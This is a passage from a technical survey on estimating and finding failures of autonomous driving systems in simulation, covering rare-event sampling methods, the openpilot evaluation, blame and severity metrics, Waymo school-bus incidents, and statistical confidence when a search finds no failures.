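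Discarding a smaller share at each level makes each probability easier to estimate but requires more levels. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) describes subset simulation, a closely related method from structural engineering that usually keeps 10% to 30% of the samples. Keeping 10% reaches a probability of 1 in 10,000 in four levels. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) points out that subset simulation needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so it suits a tester who receives one number per run.

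Splitting uses only the order of the distances, so replacing them with their logarithms would not change the estimate. It does not help when nearly all runs have the same distance. In the earlier example, the car stopped five metres short of every pedestrian except the 0.1% it failed to track. The median distance is five metres and the only runs below it are failures, so splitting can only count the failures in the first 1,000 runs, as plain sampling does.

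A second weakness is that the early levels can discard scenarios that would have led to a rare type of failure. Norden and colleagues note that splitting is unbiased, meaning its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions. But if one type of failure survives the early levels in only one repetition out of ten, nine estimates will be too low and the tenth much too high. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) says that a tester needs several repetitions to measure this variability, which requires more test runs.

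### Running openpilot in simulation

In 2019, Norden and colleagues used splitting to evaluate openpilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes on highways while a human driver supervises. They describe this as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system. At the time, openpilot had been installed in more than 4,500 vehicles and had driven over 10 million miles, but no one had published rigorous statistics on its safety.

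No one had run openpilot in a simulator before. Its neural networks came as binary files for the processor in Comma AI's dashboard camera, so the researchers used a feature of the chip maker's software to run them on ordinary computers. They wrote a substitute camera driver that passed images from CARLA to the perception module.

The test could not find faults in openpilot's low-level controller, which in a real car adjusts the steering and throttle 100 times per second to follow the planned motion. Simulating at that rate would have taken too long, so the researchers ran CARLA at 20 steps per second and had the simulator follow the plan instead.

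Two other differences probably made openpilot look less safe. The simulated car lacked radar, which most cars with openpilot have but CARLA could not simulate. It also had no driver. On the road, an attentive driver can brake, and openpilot disengages when its monitoring system detects that the driver is not paying attention.

### The traffic model and the result

Each scenario placed openpilot and five other vehicles on a one-kilometre stretch of simulated highway. Of the 426 numbers in the traffic model, 404 were weights in the last layer of a neural network that drove the other five vehicles. Researchers had trained this network to imitate drivers in recordings of real highway traffic, and varying the weights produced different driving styles. The other 22 numbers set the weather and each vehicle's starting position and speed. Starting speeds ranged from 15 to 25 metres per second.

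A run lasted up to ten seconds and returned only the smallest time to collision. With a failure threshold of 0.1 seconds, some near misses count as failures. For example, a car that is 90 centimetres behind another vehicle and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 0.09 seconds, but it may still avoid contact if the driver ahead accelerates.

About 1 in 10,000 runs failed. At an average speed of 20 metres per second, a ten-second run covers 200 metres, so 10,000 runs cover 2,000 kilometres, or about 1,250 miles. The study's headline figure of one failure per 1,250 miles comes from this conversion.

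The reference value came from about 160,000 plain runs. At the estimated rate, these would contain only about 16 failures, which gives a relative error of 25%. One standard error either way gives a range of roughly 1,000 to 1,700 miles per failure, which doesn't account for any inaccuracy in the simulation.

The figure applies only to openpilot's driving in this highway scenario. If it had matched real driving, the 10 million miles would have included about 8,000 failures, yet Norden and colleagues knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Human intervention, radar, harmless near misses and unrealistic traffic could all contribute to the gap. The only other figures available for comparison were disengagement rates, which measure how often a human takes over. Comma AI had claimed one disengagement per hour in 2018, and Waymo one per 11,000 miles, but companies had no common standard for when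 a driver should take over. The study tested a 2019 version of openpilot, so the failure rate does not apply to later versions.

### The gains from splitting and from the learned sampler

Norden and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling at equal numbers of runs. They repeated splitting seven times, starting from 450 scenarios each time. At the 0.1-second threshold, splitting's estimates had up to 10 times lower variance than plain sampling's. Plain sampling was more accurate for events more common than about 1 in 1,000, which corresponded to thresholds above 0.8 seconds. Splitting uses most of its runs to move copies of scenarios, which helps only if failures are too rare to count directly.

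The researchers then trained a normalizing flow on the failures found by splitting. A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns random noise into new scenarios through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the tester can calculate $q(x)$ for any scenario, as importance sampling requires. For the most dangerous events, the flow produced about a thousand times as many failures as plain sampling, and its estimates had about 100 times lower variance. The researchers gave plain sampling extra runs to match those used by splitting, so the comparison accounts for the runs needed to find the failures, unlike the one by O'Kelly and colleagues.

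The hundredfold gain still depends on splitting finding every important type of failure. If it misses one, the flow will rarely produce scenarios of that type, and its estimates may agree closely with one another yet all be too low.

### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels of splitting with a gradual penalty on safe scenarios. With the failure threshold at zero, the method draws from a series of distributions proportional to

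$$p(x)\, e^{-\beta_k \max(d(x),\, 0)}$$

The constant $\beta_k$ starts at zero, which gives the traffic model, and increases until most of the remaining runs are failures. With $\beta_k = 1$, a run that stays two metres clear has 14% of its original weight, and with $\beta_k = 3$ it has 0.2%. Unlike splitting, this method uses the size of the distance.

The smooth penalty lets the method follow the gradient of the distance when it changes a scenario, so its changes tend to lead towards failures. Normalizing flows transform the distributions into similar shapes, which makes consecutive distributions easier to compare. The method estimates the ratio between each consecutive pair and multiplies the ratios to get the failure probability.

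A tester without gradients can estimate them from a surrogate model of the distance to failure. Sinha and colleagues did this in a car-racing video game, where the search varied 24 numbers that shaped the track. They compared two learned drivers with almost the same average score, 903 and 899, and defined failure as a score of 150 or less. The first driver failed about 2.5 times in 100,000, and the second failed about once in 100,000.

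The table shows the typical relative error of each method over ten trials, calculated from the mean-square errors in the paper. Each method had between 50,000 and 100,000 runs, depending on the test. The values for the racing drivers include only the variation between trials.

| Test | Plain sampling | Splitting | Gradients without flows | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing (first design) | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
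| Car climbing a hill | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| First racing driver | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Second racing driver | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Splitting does not always help, even when failures are rare. It provided most of the improvement on the rocket but did worse than plain sampling on the hill-climbing car, where the failure probability was only 1.6 in 100,000. The car's failing region had a very irregular shape, and the small random steps explored it poorly.

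Gradients alone improved the racing estimates only slightly, and most of the gain came from adding the flows. The best of these estimates still had a typical error of 35%. None of the tests used a complete driving stack, so they do not show how well the method would work on one.

### Estimation methods from 2025 and 2026

Long scenarios are still difficult for importance sampling. As the number of variables grows, a few scenarios tend to receive almost all the weight, and the estimate becomes unreliable. A related problem is that a distribution over hundreds of variables has too many parameters to fit. A full covariance matrix for 202 variables, for example, has 20,503 distinct entries. In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) assume that failures vary mainly along eight directions, which reduces those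 entries to about 1,600 numbers for each component of their model.

This simpler model estimated failure probabilities most accurately in all five tests, though the better of two fitting procedures varied from test to test. The tests included a mathematical function, a vibrating mechanical system and a simulated F-16 that had to pull out of a dive despite drifting sensors. Each round took 10,000 samples. A round of that size with a driving stack in CARLA would take about three and a half days on a single machine.

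Work on driving systems has concentrated on finding failures. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with practitioners from a car manufacturer to review research on testing end-to-end driving systems. All 16 studies of testing approaches that they selected focused mainly on generating critical scenarios. In one of these studies, Ji and colleagues (2025) combine subset simulation with adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo, starting from recorded car-following traffic. The review classes this as a method for generating rare, failure-prone scenarios.

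In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks as a black box. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the researchers added noise to the truck's perceived position of that vehicle. Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs. The researchers then trained two methods that use the smallest gap between the vehicles during a run. One was adaptive stress testing, and the other trained a diffusion model, a type of generative network, on the 30% of noise sequences with the smallest gaps.

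Over 300 runs each, adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of runs and the diffusion model in 3.1%. Neither percentage is a failure probability, because both methods were designed to produce dangerous noise and the researchers did not weight the results by $p(x)/q(x)$. The diffusion model found fewer collisions, but they were far more probable, with an average log-probability of −1,491 compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. The difference is so large that the collisions found by adaptive stress testing would contribute almost nothing to the failure probability.

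Weighting the collisions would not have given the truck's real failure rate either. Warner and colleagues avoided measuring real sensors by using a noise model that represents the largest errors a sensor can make and still meet its specification. A failure probability calculated from that model would be an upper limit for a compliant sensor, assuming that smaller errors are never more dangerous. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes.

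### Errors in the traffic model

More runs cannot correct a wrong traffic model. In Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, the variance of the estimate has two parts. If $\hat{\theta}$ stands for the parameters of the traffic model, fitted to recorded data, then

$$\text{Var}(\hat{P}) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_{\hat{\theta}}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{P} \mid \hat{\theta}]\right)}_{\text{from limited data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\theta}}\left[\text{Var}(\hat{P} \mid \hat{\theta})\right]}_{\text{from limited runs}}$$

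Additional simulation reduces only the second part. A tester who treats the fitted parameters as exact will report an interval that is too narrow.

For rare failures, the error from limited data can be much larger than the error from limited simulation. Suppose the car hits only pedestrians who walk faster than 2.52 metres per second, and walking speeds are normally distributed with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The failure probability is then about 1 in 10,000. If the tester estimates the standard deviation from 100 observed pedestrians, a typical error is 0.02. Overestimating it by this amount gives a failure probability of about 1 in 3,900, and underestimating it by this amount gives about 1 in 32,000. A million runs would reduce the simulation error to 10%, but the tester would need to observe about 12,000 pedestrians to reduce the data error to the same level.

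Huang and colleagues show how to measure this uncertainty without any new runs. The tester resamples the recorded data and refits the traffic model, perhaps several hundred times. Each new model assigns different probabilities to the scenarios already run, so the tester reweights each old result by the ratio of its scenario's new probability to its old one. The spread of the resulting estimates shows how much uncertainty comes from the limited data. A black-box tester can use this method because it requires only the scenarios and their distances.

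The method assumes that the traffic model has the right form and only its parameters are uncertain. If real walking speeds do not follow a normal distribution, the fastest pedestrians may be much more common than in any of the refitted models. Recordings of human traffic have a similar gap because, as O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, the recordings do not show how people behave around automated vehicles.

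The failure rate estimated in the openpilot study depends on its assumptions about weather. The study based its driver model on recorded traffic but drew the weather from simple formulas, which produced rain in about 42% of runs. Many of the failures occurred in rain or direct sunlight. If nine out of ten occurred in rain, and it actually rains 10% of the time, reweighting the runs would change the estimate from one failure per 1,250 miles to one per 3,400. If only half occurred in rain, the estimate would be about one per 1,400 miles, because failures in dry runs would count for more.

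## What the distance leaves out about a failure

After a search finds many failures, an engineer must decide which to fix first and how. The distance to failure helps little with this. When the tester measures it between outlines, it is zero for every collision, so it can't distinguish one collision from another.

### Likelihood

The car in the earlier example, which never recognises pedestrians, hits someone who steps out after 3.5 seconds and walks at 1.4 metres per second. It also hits someone who steps out after 4.5 seconds and walks at 2.5 metres per second. Both runs have a distance of zero. But if walking speeds are normally distributed with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and all starting times are equally likely, the first pedestrian's probability density is about 830 times the second's.

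A black-box tester can usually estimate how likely a failure is without further access to the system. The tester chose the disturbance $x$, so a traffic model is enough to calculate $p(x)$. Norden and colleagues used their model to rank openpilot's failures. The median failure in rain was twice as likely as the median failure in direct sunlight, which is a reason to work on rain first. They argue that engineers should prioritize ordinary-looking failures that happen more often over exotic ones that make more striking examples.

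The ranking depends on the traffic model, which may be partly guesswork. In their left-turn experiment, Corso and colleagues had no driving data, so they chose the probabilities by hand and made larger disturbances rarer. If they had made a misleading turn signal ten times as likely at each time step, a failure that needs one such signal would have become ten times as likely, and a failure that needs two would have become a hundred times as likely.

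The ranking can also depend on how the tester describes a scenario. If the tester records the pedestrian's pace in seconds per metre instead of speed in metres per second, the ratio between the two pedestrians falls from 830 to 260, because the conversion stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Comparing the total probability of groups of similar scenarios avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which scenarios are similar.

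### Responsibility

Suppose a pedestrian walks into the bumper of a car that has been standing at the crosswalk for two seconds. In another run, a pedestrian crosses steadily in full view and the car does not brake. The distance is zero in both runs, but only the second gives the engineer something to fix. Adaptive stress testing often returns collisions of the first kind. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian in two of their three crosswalk scenarios and proposed counting only collisions for which the car was responsible.

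*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* put this proposal into practice in 2019. It used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules under which no collisions would happen if everyone followed them. Under these rules, a road user is to blame for a collision if they did not respond properly once the situation had become dangerous. Danger along the road begins when the gap is shorter than a minimum safe distance. For a car at speed $v$ behind a vehicle at speed $v_2$, this is

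$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the car's response time, $a$ is its maximum acceleration before it responds, $b$ is the minimum deceleration it must then apply, and $b_{\max}$ is the maximum deceleration of the vehicle ahead. The researchers set $\rho$ to zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay, and they set $b$ to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. A pedestrian crossing at a right angle has no speed along the road, so the formula reduces to $v^2/(2b)$, or 9.1 metres for a car at 11.17 metres per second.

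A similar formula covers sideways danger, and the rules require a response only when both dangers are present. The response depends on which danger arose last. If a pedestrian is already moving into the lane when the car comes within 9.1 metres, the car has to brake. If the car was already that close when the pedestrian turned towards it, the car only has to avoid moving sideways towards the pedestrian.

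The modified search counted a collision as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a set share of the time steps. The penalty for all other runs used the share of improper steps instead of the final distance. As printed, the formula gives a larger penalty to runs with more improper behaviour. This would steer the search away from the failures it is meant to find, so the sign is probably a misprint.

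The researchers trained one network with the original reward and one with the new reward, then drew 1,000 runs from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, it was slowing down when a pedestrian walked into its side. With the new reward, every collision included some improper behaviour by the car, and in most, that behaviour lasted more than a quarter of the run. In one collision, sensor noise caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

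Norden and colleagues object that assigning fault is partly subjective, and that sets of blame rules can contradict themselves and become unmanageably complex. The 2019 paper itself warns that the parameters affect which failures the search finds. Suppose a car travelling at 11.17 metres per second starts braking at 0.7 times gravity when it is 8.5 metres from a pedestrian in its lane, and hits the pedestrian at 2.9 metres per second. Under the experiment's setting for $b$, the car braked 0.05 seconds too late. If $b$ were 0.4 times gravity, the safe distance would be 15.9 metres and the car would have braked 0.66 seconds too late. These delays are 1% and 13% of a five-second run, so with a threshold of 10%, the crash is the car's fault only under the second setting.

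A tester can reduce this problem by keeping every collision and assigning blame afterwards. If the rule for blame changes, the tester only has to relabel the collisions, not repeat the search. But many runs then go to collisions no car could have avoided.

### Severity

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run into the street near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The distance to failure is zero in both cases, but the faster impact carries more than five times as much energy.

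The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation. According to Blad, it covers how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison puts both drivers in the same situation, so it does not show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school at that time.

The simplest way to include severity is to use the values below zero, which the convention reserves for failures:

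$$d(s) = \begin{cases} \text{smallest gap in metres} & \text{if there was no collision} \\ -\,\text{impact speed in metres per second} & \text{if there was one} \end{cases}$$

The Santa Monica collision would score about $-2.7$, and the one in Waymo's model $-6.3$. The sign remains correct and the tester still receives one number per run, but the number now jumps at the boundary because a ten-centimetre miss scores 0.1 and a collision a moment later may score $-11$. The jump does not affect methods that use only the order of the distances, such as CMA-ES, but it can distort the surrogate model in Bayesian optimisation.

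Impact speed is also only a rough guide to injury. Openpilot's crashes were glancing when the vehicles' speeds were similar and violent when they were not, but a fast sideswipe may do less harm than a slower head-on collision. A search guided by impact speed will look for the most violent crash, however improbable. An engineer who wants to reduce total harm has to multiply severity by likelihood. If collisions at 6 miles per hour are a hundred times as common as those at 14, they contribute more total impact energy, though not necessarily a greater number of serious injuries.

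### Variety

After finding one collision, a search can usually find another by having the pedestrian step out a tenth of a second later. The distance is zero for this near-duplicate, and it would also be zero for an entirely different kind of collision, such as another car rear-ending the vehicle being tested.

The 2019 study also tried to make the search find different kinds of failure, by rewarding each failure for being unlike earlier ones. It divided the path of a road user into $n$ segments and found the centre $c_i$ of each. The dissimilarity of two paths is the average distance between matching centres:

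$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_i^{(1)} - c_i^{(2)} \rVert$$

Each new failure received a bonus proportional to its average dissimilarity from the best failures so far. In the test scenario, two cars approached a crosswalk one behind the other, with a pedestrian on each side. The researchers ran tree search for the same number of iterations with each reward and kept 25 failures from each search.

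| Type of failure | Original reward | With dissimilarity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

In every failure found with the original reward, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to the car. With the bonus, the search found two weaknesses in the driving model that it had missed before, but the pedestrian still caused most of the failures.

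The tester must choose the bonus's weight, and a large weight steers the search toward strange failures rather than likely ones. Comparing paths can also miss differences between faults. If the car hits one pedestrian because it brakes late and another because it briefly loses track of them, the paths may be almost identical.

### Searching for conflicts first

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, found the same repetition in AV-Fuzzer, which uses a genetic algorithm guided by how close the vehicles come to each other. Over 100 consecutive search steps, most of its collisions were of a single type. The algorithm kept selecting the same few near-collisions as parents, so their descendants crashed in the same way.

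Their own method starts by looking for conflicts, which they define as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other. A vehicle that merges two seconds ahead of a car travelling at 11.17 metres per second is about 22 metres away. A search guided by distance would favour a harmless pass in the next lane over this run, even though a little braking by the merging vehicle could turn this run into a collision.

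In the first stage, a genetic algorithm maximises the number of conflicts in a scenario. Where two vehicles reach the same place up to 15 seconds apart, it speeds up or slows down the other vehicle by 1 metre per second to bring the arrival times closer together. After five rounds, the second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into collisions. It picks one conflict at a time and changes the other vehicle's speed shortly before the conflict, for instance by making it brake. To choose which version to continue with, it maximises

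$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (3 - \Delta t_i) + (3 - \Delta t_{\min})$$

where $\Delta t_i$ is the time in seconds between the two arrivals in conflict $i$, and $\Delta t_{\min}$ is the smallest of these times. The second stage is therefore still guided by closeness, measured in time, but it starts from a wider range of situations.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Baidu Apollo, on a straight road with two other vehicles. They compared it with AV-Fuzzer and with MOSAT, which combines several simple manoeuvres into larger changes and uses more than one objective. They also tested two reduced versions of their method. Each search had 1,600 steps, and the table gives averages over three searches.

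| Method | Collisions | Types of collision | Steps to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |
| Second stage only | 197 | 7 | — |
| Second stage only, with random changes | 123 | 4 | — |

The two-stage method and AV-Fuzzer found about as many collisions as each other, but AV-Fuzzer found fewer than half as many types. Results from reduced versions of the two-stage method suggest that both of its parts contributed. Random changes led to four types, aiming the changes at conflicts raised this to seven, and adding the first stage raised it to eleven. In one search, three new types came from a single parent scenario, in which another vehicle changed lanes and created several conflicts with the car at different places.

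The advantage over MOSAT is less certain. The two-stage method found between 9 and 12 types in each of its three searches, so its worst result equalled MOSAT's average. It also took 1,045 steps on average to find all its types, compared with 802 for MOSAT. Chen and colleagues sorted the collisions into types by looking at the vehicles' paths and actions. They acknowledge that this was a qualitative judgement, so a different person might have merged two types or split one.

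A tester who receives only a distance could not use this method, because finding conflicts requires the positions and speeds of all vehicles throughout the run.

### Cause

Distance to failure does not show what caused a failure. For example, two cars might each hit the vehicle ahead, one because its perception module reports an empty road, and the other because its planning module does not account for uncertainty in the position reported by the perception module. The distance is zero in both cases, but different teams would need to make the repairs.

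Norden and colleagues grouped openpilot's failures by their conditions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce the 426 numbers describing each scenario to two. The failures formed four visible groups when plotted this way. One direction mostly separated sunlight from rain, and the other separated small speed differences between vehicles from large ones.

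The groups pointed to perception, and only openpilot's debug output revealed the planning module's part in the sunlight crash described earlier. The output showed that after the sun blinded the camera, perception's best estimate of the position of the vehicle ahead moved much further forward. The planning module then computed a trajectory that would have been safe if that estimate had been correct.

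For example, suppose the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away, but perception estimates 45 metres with a standard deviation of 15. A planner that uses only the estimate can accelerate, while one that allows for an error of two standard deviations brakes because the gap could be 15 metres. Norden and colleagues therefore recommended improving perception in bad weather and making the planner more cautious when uncertainty is high. They showed the internal output of only one such crash, so it is unclear how many of the other failures had the same cause.

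They could make this diagnosis because openpilot's code is public. A tester without internal output can at least describe what happened around the car. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for failure descriptions written in signal temporal logic, rather than for single runs. A description might be "at some point in the first two seconds, the pedestrian walks faster than 2 metres per second". A person can read this and judge whether it is realistic, which they can't do with a list of 600 disturbance values.

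According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the search used genetic programming, which combines and alters formulas as a genetic algorithm combines and alters scenarios. It favoured descriptions that produced likely failures. In left-turn and crosswalk scenarios, it found more failures than an importance sampling baseline, and those failures were more likely to occur.

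Such a description still covers only the car's surroundings. For openpilot's crash, it might be "direct sunlight and a slower vehicle ahead", which is accurate but does not lead an engineer to the planning module.

### Broken rules without a near miss

A car passes a stationary school bus at a distance of 3 metres. That distance is the same whether the bus is parked and empty or loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In the second case, the driver has broken Texas law, which requires drivers to stop and remain stopped.

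In late 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on before the buses had switched off their signals, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted. The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, it sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus and needing to move. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated the software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

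A search for small gaps would have had no reason to examine these runs. The remedy is to write the traffic rule as a requirement of its own. If $\ell(t)$ is the distance the car still has to travel to reach the bus, and is negative once the car has passed it, the margin for this rule is

$$\rho = \min_{t \,:\, \text{signals on}} \ell(t)$$

A car that waits 5 metres short of the bus until the signals turn off scores 5, however close its software came to driving on. A car that drives past while the signals are on scores below zero. The margin therefore identifies a violation once it has happened but barely helps a search find the first one.

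The tester also has to think of each rule in advance, write a requirement for it in each jurisdiction, and use a simulator that includes flashing lights and stop arms. Even these steps may not cover the whole system. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin in January 2026, after the software update. The robotaxi stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without a crash. A simulation of the driving stack alone would not have reproduced this violation, because the wrong answer came from a person outside the stack.

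According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

### The price of extra signals

The program that calculates the distance could also take impact speed, blame and traffic rules into account and still return one number. This would reveal little about the driving stack, but it would make the number harder to interpret. Suppose the program subtracts 2 from the gap in metres for each broken rule. A score of 1 could then mean a lawful run with a gap of 1 metre or a run that broke one rule with a gap of 3 metres. The second run would also count as safe, because its score is positive.

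Separate signals avoid this confusion but reveal more. Suppose a manufacturer reports the impact speed of every collision. A tester has a pedestrian step out 6 metres ahead of the car in one run and 8 metres ahead in another, with the same approach speed, and receives impact speeds of 8.92 and 7.45 metres per second. If the car brakes at a constant rate after the same delay, that rate is

$$\frac{8.92^2 - 7.45^2}{2 \times (8 - 6)} \approx 6.0 \text{ metres per second squared}$$

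The distance is zero in both runs, so it shows nothing about the braking. The kind of internal output that explained openpilot's crash would show much more, including how the planning module treats uncertainty.

A manufacturer could limit what it discloses by releasing extra information only about failed runs, after the search has ended. That would be enough to assign blame, rank the failures by severity and look for causes. It would not help a search find new kinds of failure, because the search needs that information while it is still choosing scenarios. It also would not reveal an illegal pass at 3 metres, because that run counts as a failure only if the tester has already made the rule it breaks part of the requirement.

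## What a search that finds no failure shows

Suppose a search runs the crosswalk scenario thousands of times and every distance to failure is positive. This result justifies calling the car safe only if the search would probably have found a failure had there been one, and if the simulated traffic and driving stack match those on the road. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary falsification methods guarantee nothing about the failures they did not find. The Stanford AI Lab lists the same problem among the field's open questions.

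### Zero failures in independent runs

The chance of missing a failure is easiest to calculate when the tester draws every scenario independently from the traffic model. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ runs are all safe is $(1-p)^N$. To have 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs enough runs to make this chance at most 5% at that value:

$$(1 - 0.0001)^N \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

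At 30 seconds per run, this takes one machine about ten days. Corso and colleagues give a different bound for the same situation, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value:

$$2e^{-2N \times 0.0001^2} \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \geq \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.0001^2} \approx 184 \text{ million}$$

These runs would take about 175 years. A tester who has seen no failures has no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any quantities between 0 and 1 and so allows for much more variation than rare failures produce. The bound is also two-sided, but a one-sided version would still require about 150 million runs.

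The 95% means that a car with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or more would pass all 29,956 runs at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular car is safe, which also depends on a prior belief about how likely the car was to be safe before the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares assessors with different cautious priors. They all need the same number of failure-free results to reach 95% confidence, but one of them loses all confidence after a single failure.

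A bound of 1 in 10,000 is also weak for a car. In the openpilot study, that rate corresponded to one failure per 1,250 miles. Showing that the rate is below one failure per million miles in the same scenario would take about 24 million runs without a failure. At 30 seconds per run, that is 23 years.

The calculation assumes that nothing changes during the test. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) use the same formula in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, and they require independent starting situations and a system that stays the same throughout. If the developers update the stack after 20,000 runs, those runs don't count towards the bound for the new version.

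The bound also applies only to the traffic in the model. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it always snows. If 1% of test scenarios are snowy and the car fails in 1% of those, its failure probability is 1 in 10,000 in the test but 1 in 100 for that owner.

Differences between the simulator and the road weaken the bound further. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example in which near misses occurred in 17 of 500 road scenarios and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones. The two rates are allowed to differ by up to 2 percentage points. With that tolerance, 2% of real runs could still fail even if the simulator never produced a failure.

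### Runs chosen by a search

Neither bound applies to scenarios chosen by an optimiser. Both assume that every run has the same chance $p$ of failing, but an optimiser chooses each scenario based on the distances from earlier runs. It may run 30,000 small variations of a scenario in which an oncoming car passes harmlessly in the next lane. All of them can be safe even if the vehicle under test hits one pedestrian in a hundred.

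A search that finds no failure can also be stronger evidence of safety than random sampling that finds none, if the search is good at finding failures. Suppose half of all stacks at this stage of development have a serious fault. If the search finds such a fault 90% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 9%. If it finds the fault only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 41%. A tester can estimate the success rate by planting known faults in a stack, but the estimate may not apply to other kinds of fault.

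No search can guarantee a success rate for every stack. Srivastava considers failures scattered so that earlier results don't help locate them. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the scenarios, no strategy has more than an $m\varepsilon$ chance of hitting one in $m$ runs. For failures in 1 in 10,000 scenarios, 360 runs have at most a 3.6% chance. Real failures usually cluster, so this is a worst case, but a tester who sees only safe runs cannot rule it out.

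Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, separate two claims a tester might make after such a search. The first is that the system has no failure mode, which they define as a sufficiently large group of inputs on which its average performance is below a target. The second is only that this particular testing strategy will not find one. They prove that the two claims become equivalent as the testing budget grows, if the strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists. Without this property, passing the test supports only the second claim. Their work concerns AI systems in general, but the distinction also applies to a driving stack.

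Deciding when to stop can also distort the result. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated flipping a fair coin 200 times and testing for bias at five points along the way. Each test had a nominal error rate of 5%, but together they had a false positive rate of 16.5%. The rate was 3.1% with an e-process, which allows the tester to stop at any point.

An e-process works like a series of bets against a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that the failure probability is at least $p_0$, or 1 in 10,000, and the tester bets that it is $p_1$, or 1 in 50,000. Each run multiplies the tester's stake by

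$$\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \approx 1.00008 \text{ if it is safe}, \qquad \frac{p_1}{p_0} = 0.2 \text{ if it fails}$$

If the hypothesis is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so the tester can reject the hypothesis as soon as the stake gets there. That takes about 37,400 safe runs if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 20,100 more.

This lets the tester stop at any time, but not choose scenarios freely. If a search picks only pedestrians who clear the road early, the stake will grow even when the overall failure probability is above $p_0$. Reserving half of the runs for random search helps here too, if those runs are independent draws from the traffic model. After about 60,000 runs without a failure, the independent half supports the bound of 1 in 10,000, and the tester has used the other 30,000 runs to try to disprove it.

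### Using the distances to clear a region

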